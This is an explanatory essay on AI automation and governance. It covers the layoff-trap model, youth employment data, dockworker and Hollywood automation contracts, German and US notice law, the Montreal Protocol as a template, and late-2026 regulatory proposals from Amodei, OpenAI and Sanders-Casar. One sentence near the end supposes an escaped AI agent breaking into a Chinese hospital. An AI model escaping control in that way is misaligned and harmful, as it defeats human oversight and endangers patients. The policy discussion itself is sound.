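A customer can have all six terms in writing and still be unprepared. The most common sign is probably a fallback that nobody has tried. For example, the contract may name a second supplier, but no one has sent it a real claim, and the staff who are supposed to step in may not have settled a claim unaided for a year.

A staged release can be equally hollow if the developer fixes the launch date before the selected testers get the model, because their findings can then change the publicity but not the release. Customers can ask what the developer changed in response to the testers' findings, and what result would have made it delay the launch.

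Records of human review can also suggest that reviewers are approving a model's decisions without reading them. If a model gets 1% of claims wrong and a manager checks 2,000 of its decisions, the manager should find about 20 mistakes. If the log shows 2,000 approvals and no corrections, the manager is probably not reading the decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to count how often people overrule the model.

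The insurer can test most of this on a quiet afternoon by switching the model off, seeing who notices, and timing how long the next claim takes to settle.

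## Negotiating with workers before their jobs are replaced

An insurer that keeps enough claims handlers to process claims without its AI model pays wages that a competitor may avoid. This gives each insurer a reason to dismiss its handlers before the others do. But if employers everywhere do the same, they may all lose, because dismissed workers are also customers.

### Ten employers and ten jobs

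Suppose ten firms sell to the same town, and each employs one worker for 50,000 a year. Software could do each worker's job for 20,000 a year, so replacing a worker saves the firm 30,000. A dismissed worker earns 10,000 a year from odd jobs and so spends 40,000 less, with the reduction spread evenly across the ten firms. The firms' other costs stay the same.

A firm that replaces its worker saves 30,000 and bears only 4,000 of the loss it causes, so it gains 26,000 whatever the other nine firms do. But if all ten firms replace a worker, each saves 30,000 and loses 40,000 (4,000 for each dismissal), which leaves it 10,000 worse off than if nobody had been dismissed.

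This is a prisoner's dilemma, so it would not help if the ten owners met and agreed that they were making a mistake. A pact to avoid dismissals would need at least eight members to be in their joint interest, because each dismissal would save one member 30,000 but cost the members a combined 28,000 if there were seven of them and 32,000 if there were eight. Each of the eight could still gain 26,000 by cheating, and the two firms outside would go ahead anyway. Such a pact might also break competition law.

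*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a more general version in which firms choose what share of their tasks to automate, and each further task is harder to automate than the last. Let *s* be the saving per task, *ℓ* the spending lost per task, *N* the number of firms, and *k* a measure of how quickly the difficulty rises. A firm acting alone automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, but the firms' combined profit would be highest if each automated a share (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

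In one of their examples, seven firms can buy AI for 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and dismissed workers recover 30% of their pay. With *k* equal to a full wage, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for the owners. Because the 35% is calculated without counting workers' losses, a planner who also cared about workers would choose less.

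In this model, more competition makes the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller part of the loss. More productive AI also makes it worse, because each firm automates further to take sales from its rivals, but they all do it and no firm's market share changes.

### Where the money goes

Many economists doubt that automation destroys spending in this way. In the example, the 50,000 that used to be a wage now goes to the firm's owners, who get 30,000, and the software company, which gets 20,000, and both can spend or invest it. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* makes this objection to a widely read essay by Citrini Research in which AI layoffs cause a slump by 2028. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, added that automation lowers prices, which leaves customers with more to spend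 on other things. New kinds of work may also emerge.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that owners would have to spend an implausible amount. Even if the owners in the example spent all their savings at the ten firms, they would replace only 30,000 of the missing 40,000. But the model leaves out where the money paid for the software goes, and that money is also someone's income. The model covers one industry over one period, and its basic form holds wages fixed and assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. When the economists relax the last two assumptions, the gap usually narrows without closing. If dismissed workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too slowly rather than too quickly.

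The objection is therefore a strong argument against the claim that total spending must collapse, but it is less reassuring for the people dismissed, since money can keep circulating without reaching them. Output per person rose while wages stagnated in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, a period the economist Robert Allen named Engels' pause.

The speed of job replacement also matters. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) models how workers' share of income changes as AI removes some jobs and creates others. The share holds up if new jobs appear fast enough, settles at a lower level if they appear somewhat more slowly, and spirals down if AI improves very quickly. The exact tipping point deserves little trust, because in the paper's short proof a stronger displacement effect makes the economy more stable, the opposite of Chen's conclusion.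 *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), which presents another model, notes that nobody yet has the linked data on AI use and workers' incomes needed for a proper estimate.

Large organisations also change slowly. The economist Anil Kashyap, quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, thinks that those in the Citrini scenario respond "way, way more quickly than is plausible". If he is right, employers and workers have time to negotiate. But Block, a payments company, cut nearly half its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

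### What has happened to jobs so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The 19% is a difference between two groups, so it does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs.

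The gap has widened since the three economists first reported it in August 2025, and according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, others have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. The cause is in dispute. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute the gap to remote work. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries from 2017 to 2025. The jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home, so a study that looks only at AI may attribute the effects of both to AI. When Lambert and Schindler estimated the two effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

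Two other studies also suggest that remote work may have hurt young workers. Federal Reserve researchers cited by Fortune (2026) estimated that remote work could explain up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young*, 2026).

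Remote work better explains how the decline began. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring started to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. It is less obvious why remote work would still be widening the gap in 2026, unless its effects are very slow. The newsletter suggests that the two causes are connected, because remote work turned junior jobs into well-defined tasks that employers could then give to AI.

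Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in March 2026, compared with 4.2% for all workers. That is high for people with degrees, but far below pandemic levels and not the spike that mass replacement would cause.

Unemployment figures may be a poor guide, however, if employers reduce staff by leaving posts empty. Chen expects hiring freezes to come before layoffs and to be the hardest change to detect, since nobody files a claim for a job that was never advertised. A freeze would also fit the payroll records, in which experienced workers are doing much better than beginners. Freezes matter for negotiation because they affect people looking for work, while unions represent people who already have jobs.

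### The Pacific ports in 1960

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that bargaining cannot solve the employers' problem. If one firm's workers win compensation, its rivals still suffer the lost sales, and firms that promise one another to hold back can break those promises. But they do not consider a contract between one union and all the competing employers in an industry. Such a contract binds the rivals to the same terms, can be enforced by an arbitrator, and is largely exempt from American competition law.

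The best-known example comes from the docks of the US Pacific coast, where gangs of men loaded most cargo piece by piece in the 1950s. Rules protected their jobs by limiting the weight of each load, fixing the size of gangs, and making dockworkers handle some cargo twice. Harry Bridges, who led the dockworkers' union, concluded that it could not keep machines out for ever and should sell its rules while employers would still pay for them.

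Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could change work methods and use labour-saving devices, and they no longer had to hire unnecessary men. The agreement ended double handling and kept the old load limits only where the work was still done in the old way. A basic gang of about eight men could do any job that needed little lifting by hand, with two more men to unload cargo by hand and four more to load it.

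The union kept some protections. Employers could not impose a speedup, which the agreement defined as putting an onerous workload on an individual. Men could stop work over a real danger, though the union promised that "health and safety will not be used as a gimmick". But if the two sides could not agree on how many men a new method needed, the employer could use its own number until the dispute was settled.

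In return, the employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to $1.5 million already collected, or $29 million in all. The fund had two main purposes:

- **A pay guarantee.** If the new methods left too little work, the fund would make up dockworkers' pay to an agreed number of hours a week. It would not do so if trade fell in a recession.
- **Other benefits, including pensions.** These encouraged older men to retire, and the two sides could also bring in compulsory early retirement.

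If the money ran out, the benefits would shrink in proportion, so the workers bore the risk that machines would replace more of them than expected. Employers could withhold up to $13,650, about a full day's contribution, for each day of an illegal stoppage. After 18 months, either side could ask for a review of the fund's purposes, and an arbitrator would settle any disagreement. The agreement ran until July 1966.

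The guarantee covered "present fully registered" dockworkers and clerks, "minus attrition". Employers did not have to replace men who left, so the workforce could shrink without dismissals. *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, an online encyclopedia article, explains that partly registered "B" men, who got work only after all the fully registered men had been called, could not claim the new benefits. Casual workers, and young men who might have joined the docks later, had even less protection.

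The clauses refer to pallets and "unitized" loads but not to containers, which had been crossing the Pacific only since 1958. The union had nevertheless accepted containers by allowing any labour-saving device. Trade grew so quickly in the 1960s that the pay guarantee went largely unused, and much of the leftover money was shared among the fully registered men. Most historians think the employers saved far more than the $29 million they paid.

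Containers then moved work away from the docks, because people in inland warehouses, often outside the union, could pack and unpack them for lower pay. This was one reason Pacific dockworkers struck for more than four months in 1971 and 1972. They won a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men and 18 for B men. By 1980 the ports were handling far more cargo with fewer registered dockworkers.

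The agreement succeeded for the workers it covered, who shared in the gains and mostly kept their jobs until they retired, but it did much less for everybody else. The union made this kind of exchange again in 2008, when it accepted automated terminals in return for substantial benefits, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*. The association also reports that paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. But the association represents employers, and automated terminals may have drawn ships, and therefore work, away from the others.

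### The Atlantic ports and Hollywood

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts have tried harder to keep machines out. Their union struck for three days in October 2024 and later won a six-year contract, which members ratified in February 2025. Hollywood writers and actors struck for months in 2023, partly over AI.

| Contract | What employers may do | What workers receive | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
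| Pacific ports, 1960 | Use any labour-saving method | A fund, a pay guarantee and pensions | Until July 1966 |
| Atlantic and Gulf ports, 2025 | Use partly automated equipment once staffing is agreed, but none that works without people | A 62% pay rise over six years | Until September 2030 |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Give writers AI-generated text to work on, if they say so | Full credit and pay as if a person had started from nothing | Until May 2026 |
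| Hollywood actors, 2023 | Make and use digital copies of actors who consent | Pay for the days a copy made on set replaces | Until June 2026 |

All four contracts send disputes to arbitration. On the Pacific coast in 1960, the employer could go ahead while an arbitrator considered the staffing, but on the Atlantic coast, staffing has to be settled before the equipment comes in. This gives the union more power to delay, and it also gives the ports' customers more reason to complain of high costs. The ban protects jobs only while ships keep using the ports.

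Studios can still use AI under the writers' contract, but AI output does not count as literary material, so a studio cannot give software the credit or pay a writer less for "rewriting" a machine's draft. A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent. The union also won a minimum number of writers on many series, which protects jobs more directly than the AI clauses do. The contract did not settle whether studios could train models on writers' scripts, but the union reserved the right to object.

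Studios must get an actor's consent for a digital copy after giving the actor a reasonably specific description of how they will use it. They may not use copies of background actors to avoid hiring the required minimum number. A studio that wants to replace an actor with a wholly artificial performer must notify the union and bargain with it, but the contract sets no price and does not give the union a veto.

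Most of these clauses depend on someone noticing a breach. An actor can recognise her own face on screen, but a writer may never find out that an outline came from a chatbot. The Hollywood contracts' short terms partly make up for this, because both unions could renegotiate the AI terms within three years. The dockworkers' contract gives them more security by lasting until 2030, but AI could change a great deal before they can renegotiate.

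### What to negotiate, and in what order

An employer that wants to automate without badly damaging relations with its staff, or a union that wants more than severance pay, can borrow from these contracts. Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims handlers at 50,000 a year each. It expects AI to make 20 of the jobs unnecessary, saving 30,000 a year per job, or 600,000 in total.

The insurer should notify the handlers before it signs a contract with a supplier, while they can still influence which tasks it automates. Once it has signed, they can bargain only over the terms on which people leave. The surveys described earlier suggest that handlers would gladly give up some of their tasks.

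Next, the insurer gives the handlers' representatives **information** on the tasks it is considering automating, the results it expects, the likely savings, and how many vacancies it plans to leave unfilled. It will probably ask them to keep some of this confidential, and they will probably want their own expert to check the supplier's claims.

In **a trial**, the software runs alongside the staff for a fixed period. The measure of success is chosen beforehand, and nobody is dismissed before the trial ends. Handlers can then point out the software's errors, which Commonwealth Bank of Australia discovered only after announcing its cuts. But the handlers' corrections may also improve the system that replaces them. The two sides therefore need to settle what happens to the handlers who take part, because without an agreement they would have good reason not to report errors.

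**The gains** are easier to divide before anyone knows exactly how large they will be. A fixed sum, like the Pacific employers' $5 million a year, gives workers certainty but no extra money if the technology does better than expected. Atlantic dockworkers have received a royalty on containers since the 1960s, so their payments rise as container use grows. Workers could also take their share as shorter hours. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper, argues that firms rarely offer this because a rival that keeps longer hours can produce more.

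**Retraining or exit pay** is for workers who lose their jobs. Retraining helps most when it leads to a particular vacancy. The insurer could also avoid dismissals by waiting for handlers to leave. If ten leave each year anyway, it will be down to 80 in two years, having paid for an average of 15 surplus handlers in the first year and five in the second. That comes to 20 annual wages, or 1 million, the same as giving each of the 20 a year's pay to leave at once. But if the insurer waits, the surplus handlers can do useful work in the meantime.

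Exit pay also costs each employer less when all of them pay it. If one of the ten firms in the earlier example pays its dismissed worker 10,000, and the worker spends it evenly among the ten, the firm gets 1,000 back in sales. If all ten firms pay and their workers spend the money the same way, each firm gets 10,000 back. An individual employer will still resist, so a union has good reason to bargain with the whole industry at once.

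**A review** needs a date, a trigger, and a rule for what happens while the two sides disagree. The trigger could be a new model that can handle twice as many claims without human help. As with a halt between developers, the rule is needed to cover the period of the dispute, and here it has to settle whether the insurer may expand the system during that time.

Governments can make some of this cheaper, for example through the tax incentives and wage insurance mentioned at the start. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also suggests training grants, and thinks societies should readily accept the inefficiency of such measures because the gains from AI are likely to offset it. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in other people paying for its effects, though he also suggests taxing "relevant companies" if job losses prove large and permanent.

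### Legal rights in Germany and the United States

German law requires several of these steps, while American law mostly requires employers to warn workers. In Germany, employees in any workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which represents them separately from any union.

| | German works councils | US federal notice law |
|---|---|---|
| When the employer must speak | While it is still planning | 60 days before the layoff |
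| What workers can demand | Information, an expert on AI, talks, and a compensation plan | The notice itself |
| What happens if they disagree | A conciliation board can impose the compensation plan | The employer goes ahead |
| Which employers it covers | For major changes, those with more than 20 employees | Those with at least 100, for layoffs of at least 50 at one site |

A German works council cannot usually stop an employer from cutting jobs for business reasons. It has more power over the software, because the employer needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Many AI systems fall under this rule because they record what their users do. But in January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, since the employer could not see how they used it. More than nine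 in ten eligible workplaces have no council, although the larger ones usually have one.

Under the American law, passed in 1988, an employer that doesn't give the required notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits, so a company in a hurry can choose to pay the penalty instead. Sixty days' notice gives workers enough time to look for another job, but by then the employer has normally bought the software. Workers with a union are better off, because the employer generally has to bargain at least over the effects of the layoffs.

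Some states have stricter rules. Since 2023, New Jersey has required 90 days' notice of large layoffs and severance of a week's pay for each year of service. Someone who earned $50,000 a year and had worked there for ten years would get about $9,600. New York also requires 90 days' notice, and in March 2025 it added a question to its form about whether automation contributed to the layoffs. The answers could eventually help settle the argument about AI and jobs, but employers decide for themselves what counts as a cause, and few will want the publicity of saying yes.

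None of these notice laws applies to an employer that simply stops hiring.

### Who is not at the table

Only about 6% of workers in American private companies belong to a union. The rest can ask for advance notice, a trial period or severance pay, but they have no contract that an arbitrator could enforce. An employer may still consult them because they know the work, but it can stop whenever their answers become inconvenient.

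American antitrust law also makes it hard for freelancers to negotiate together, because it treats them as separate businesses. Translators who jointly refused to correct machine translations for less than their old rates could be breaking the law, as the Supreme Court ruled that Washington, D.C. lawyers had done when they boycotted court work in 1983. By contrast, the European Commission published guidelines in 2022 that allow many self-employed people who work alone to bargain together.

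Workers abroad can lose their jobs because of a decision they had no part in. When an American or Swedish company replaces customer service agents with a chatbot, many of those agents may work for a contractor in another country. A union at the company's head office has no right to bargain for them, and it may even prefer that the cuts happen abroad.

People who have not been hired yet are the hardest to protect, because a deal can benefit existing staff by reducing future hiring. If the insurer cuts its 20 jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled, every current handler keeps a job, but nobody new is hired for two years. The Pacific dockworkers accepted the same arrangement in 1960. A union could protect future workers by demanding a fixed number of trainee places each year, though its members would have to give up some of their gains to fund them.

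## Turning an agreement among a few into rules for all

A pact among developers to slow down benefits those outside it, unlike an employment contract, which can hurt people who have not been hired yet. While the members wait, an outsider can sell to their customers, hire their impatient engineers and catch up. The outsider may be a newcomer, an established company that disagrees with the pact, or a company in a country whose government welcomes the advantage.

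Even without a pact, developers that hold back releases already face competitors that don't. Anthropic was holding back general releases of new frontier models by the end of November 2026. Google had not promised to do the same, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counted four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

A conditional promise can stop a pact from starting with too few members, but it can't make the last few join. The members also need a way to put those who stay out at a disadvantage. The most successful example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

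### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were a health hazard, but it then spent a decade opposing regulation. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

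DuPont backed international limits on CFCs in 1986. The American government might otherwise have regulated alone, which would have restrained DuPont but not its European rivals. DuPont also expected to sell substitutes, which cost more and would find few buyers while CFCs remained legal. But it opposed a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify one. Eleven days later a panel led by NASA published new evidence linking CFCs to ozone loss, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

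In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. The treaty would take effect in January 1989 only if at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so it could not start without the big users.

Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They later had to stop selling CFCs to non-members and buying products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A non-member could escape these restrictions by proving that it obeyed the treaty's limits.

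Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for the switch. In 1990 the members set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. It began with $160 million for three years and would get another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

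Halving CFC use, as the Montreal Protocol first required, would not have been enough to save the ozone layer. But the treaty requires scientists to review the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds vote can then tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, even for countries that voted against. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to 1996. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

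### How trade limits made joining worthwhile

Suppose there are ten equal countries. A country that gives up CFCs loses 6, and its restraint is worth 1 to every country, including itself. If *k* countries join an agreement to give up CFCs, each member gets *k* − 6 and each outsider gets *k*. A country that joins loses 6 and gains 1 from its own restraint, so joining always leaves it 5 worse off than staying out.

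Now suppose the members stop trading with outsiders, and that each outsider loses 1 per member as a result. This loss cancels the benefit of the members' restraint, so an outsider gets 0.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Outsider with free trade | Outsider with trade limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | – | – |

If a treaty has seven members and trade is free, an outsider gets 7 by staying out and only 2 by joining. With trade limits, it gets 0 by staying out, so it joins, and the two remaining outsiders have even more reason to follow. But if there are only three members, a fourth would get −2 by joining, so it stays out despite the limits. The trade limits turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a rule that the treaty takes effect only with seven members ensures that nobody is bound by it while it has too few members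 to be worth joining.

The example leaves out the members' own lost sales, which would be large if most countries stayed outside and might tempt the members to drop the restrictions. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett credits the trade limits with much of the treaty's success. But the fund and cheaper substitutes also encouraged countries to join, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

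### How far the comparison holds for AI

CFC producers had other products to sell in place of CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. Models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. A hospital may be able to manage with last year's model, but the model's developer has no equally profitable product to sell in place of next year's.

AI and CFCs are more alike in their number of producers. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and there are about as many frontier AI developers. Chip production is even more concentrated, since a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. However, a model is far easier to copy than a CFC factory once its weights are published or stolen.

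The largest difference is in measurement. Scientists can measure ozone from the ground and CFCs in the air thousands of miles from the factory that released them. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Inspectors of AI systems have no equivalent of an air sample, and experts do not agree on a unit for measuring danger.

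The ozone problem was also easier because American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would prevent enough skin cancers to justify the cost to the United States, even if no other country followed. The treaty's largest participant therefore needed less persuading than an AI developer that expects to lose its market by slowing down alone.

The trade limits are the part most worth borrowing. Governments could refuse to buy from developers that reject common rules, or require compliance for access to their markets. The European Union's AI Act already covers foreign companies that offer their general-purpose models there, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. That gives a company abroad a reason to comply without its own government agreeing to anything, but it doesn't restrain a developer that keeps its best model for internal use.

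### Three proposals from late 2026

On 30 November, both Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published plans for common rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a much stricter bill in September.

| | Amodei's five principles | Altman and Brockman's post | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | No training or use of models that cross set thresholds without matching safeguards | Limits on how capable AI may become relative to people | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in other advanced development |
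| AI that helps build its successor | A wait of 60 to 90 days for each significantly stronger model | No specific rule | A ban on AI developing new AI in place of people |
| Who checks | Government agencies or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Not stated | A new federal department |
| Penalty | The government can block a model | Not stated | Dissolution of the company and up to 20 years in prison |
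| Other countries | Export controls on China, along with safety talks | Shared international standards | Agreements and export controls to extend the ban worldwide |

Amodei's first principle calls for risk assessments of a developer's internal training and use as well as its public releases, according to Infocom. The second and third would make tests compulsory and give evaluators access like an employee's. The fourth is the wait, which a qualified agency could extend. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep AI from speeding up its own development too quickly for people to study each new model. The fifth would let the government block training or deployment when safeguards have not kept up with capabilities.

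These rules would be a minimum that states could exceed. Amodei also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him on liability in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with both points.

Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, OpenAI had called for common measurements and incident reports, with the United States in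 the lead.

Still, a capability limit has an advantage over a waiting period, because it holds a developer back until the safeguards are ready. A developer that only has to wait 90 days after each model can keep building stronger ones indefinitely, however little it learns in between. Amodei's fifth principle would work much like a capability limit, so the two companies' positions are closer than their preferred measures suggest.

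The bill's effect would depend on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes in its definition any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers only to AI that exceeds people in most domains. Under the broader wording, a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale are illegal, and the new department would have to supervise their destruction. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill anyway, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

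### State laws and the next Congress

States have moved faster than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

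Neither law sets a waiting period or lets officials stop a training run. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the roughly $81 billion Anthropic raised when it sold shares in November. But the laws make it riskier to abandon a promise quietly, because a developer that ignores its own published framework can now face a penalty.

The federal government has repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Amodei called "far too blunt", according to Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a larger bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

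Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have called for a law that addresses public fears about AI, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). But Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Trump can still veto whatever they pass. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach the president, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

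Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Amodei's milder plan also met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). A ban therefore has little chance before the next president takes office in January 2029, and a compulsory wait doesn't have much more.

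Narrower measures have better prospects. In September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up existing AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Trump has also accepted some oversight, including a voluntary process created in June for developers to share models with the government before release. Congress could make that process compulsory without dictating how fast developers build AI. The new committee chairs can also demand documents and testimony from developers without the president's signature, which could expose broken promises even if Congress passes no law.

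### How closely China follows

Trump argues that strict rules would let China catch up. The strength of that argument depends partly on how far behind Chinese developers are, and the available measures suggest months rather than years:

- **Chinese models.** In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023 on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months.
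- **Open-weight models.** On the same index, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average.
- **Amodei's estimate.** In his November essay he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months.

The two Epoch AI averages are hard to reconcile, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Both also predate the faster progress of 2026 and cover only released models, so they exclude any stronger models that developers are using internally.

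Suppose American law required developers to wait 90 days after each significantly stronger model. A developer that trained two such models a year would lose about six months a year if each wait delayed its progress by the full 90 days. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-month lead over them would last one year and a 12-month lead would last two. With 60-day waits, the same leads would last about 18 months and three years.

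The real loss would probably be smaller. American developers could continue other research during the wait, and Chinese developers that learn from American models would have less to copy. Some of them use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. The objection that restraint gives up the lead is still serious for a slowdown of several years, but it is much weaker against a single wait of two or three months.

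Amodei's reply is to lengthen the lead over China. In The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he argues for combining rules at home with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on China's remote use of data centres, better protection of model weights, and action against distillation. He wants Congress to add three bills to the annual defence bill. The MATCH Act would press allies to copy American controls on chipmaking equipment, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location.

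### Talking to China while restricting it

On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could help Beijing decide quickly whether it was under attack if an escaped AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital, but it doesn't oblige either government to slow anything down.

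The American and Chinese governments have tried to coordinate on AI before. At talks in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials protested about American technology restrictions. That November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden nevertheless agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was possible partly because neither side had to give up a commercial advantage.

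China has objected to export controls and exclusive clubs for years. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed technological barriers and groups that keep other countries from developing AI, and called for the United Nations to play a central role. Chinese leaders would have an obvious reason to distrust a capability limit that American companies wrote while they were ahead, because the United States would keep its lead if everyone stopped at today's level.

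Export controls make that distrust worse, although they also give American developers more time to be careful. The ozone treaty's trade limits also put pressure on outsiders, but a country could end the limits by joining or by proving that it obeyed the rules. The controls Amodei wants would apply to China no matter how careful its developers were. They can slow China down, but they give it no reason to accept common rules, and they encourage it to make its own chips.

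Governments could sell some chips to data centres that accept inspections. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would help inspectors find those chips. But while a country can stop trading CFCs with an outsider at any time, ending chip sales would not recover the chips already delivered. China could accept inspections for a year, build up a large stock and then expel the inspectors. Small deliveries would limit the damage. So would chips that stop working without a renewed licence, if engineers can make the locks hard to break. American officials who fear military use may still refuse to allow the sales, but without such an offer China has little to gain by joining the agreement.

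### Who should set the pace

Developers know the most about their models, and critics think this gives them too much influence over the rules. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that rules aimed at companies with many lawyers let those companies write the rules and shut others out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but observes that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Other developers have spent money to influence the rules. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that lobbies for industry-friendly policies.

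A rule can be good even if its supporters profit from it. DuPont expected to profit from the limits on CFCs, and those limits protected the ozone layer. Lawmakers can protect small companies by exempting them, as California does with its $500 million revenue threshold. But a small company can train a dangerous model before it earns that much, so lawmakers need to bring newcomers under the rules as soon as their models become dangerous.

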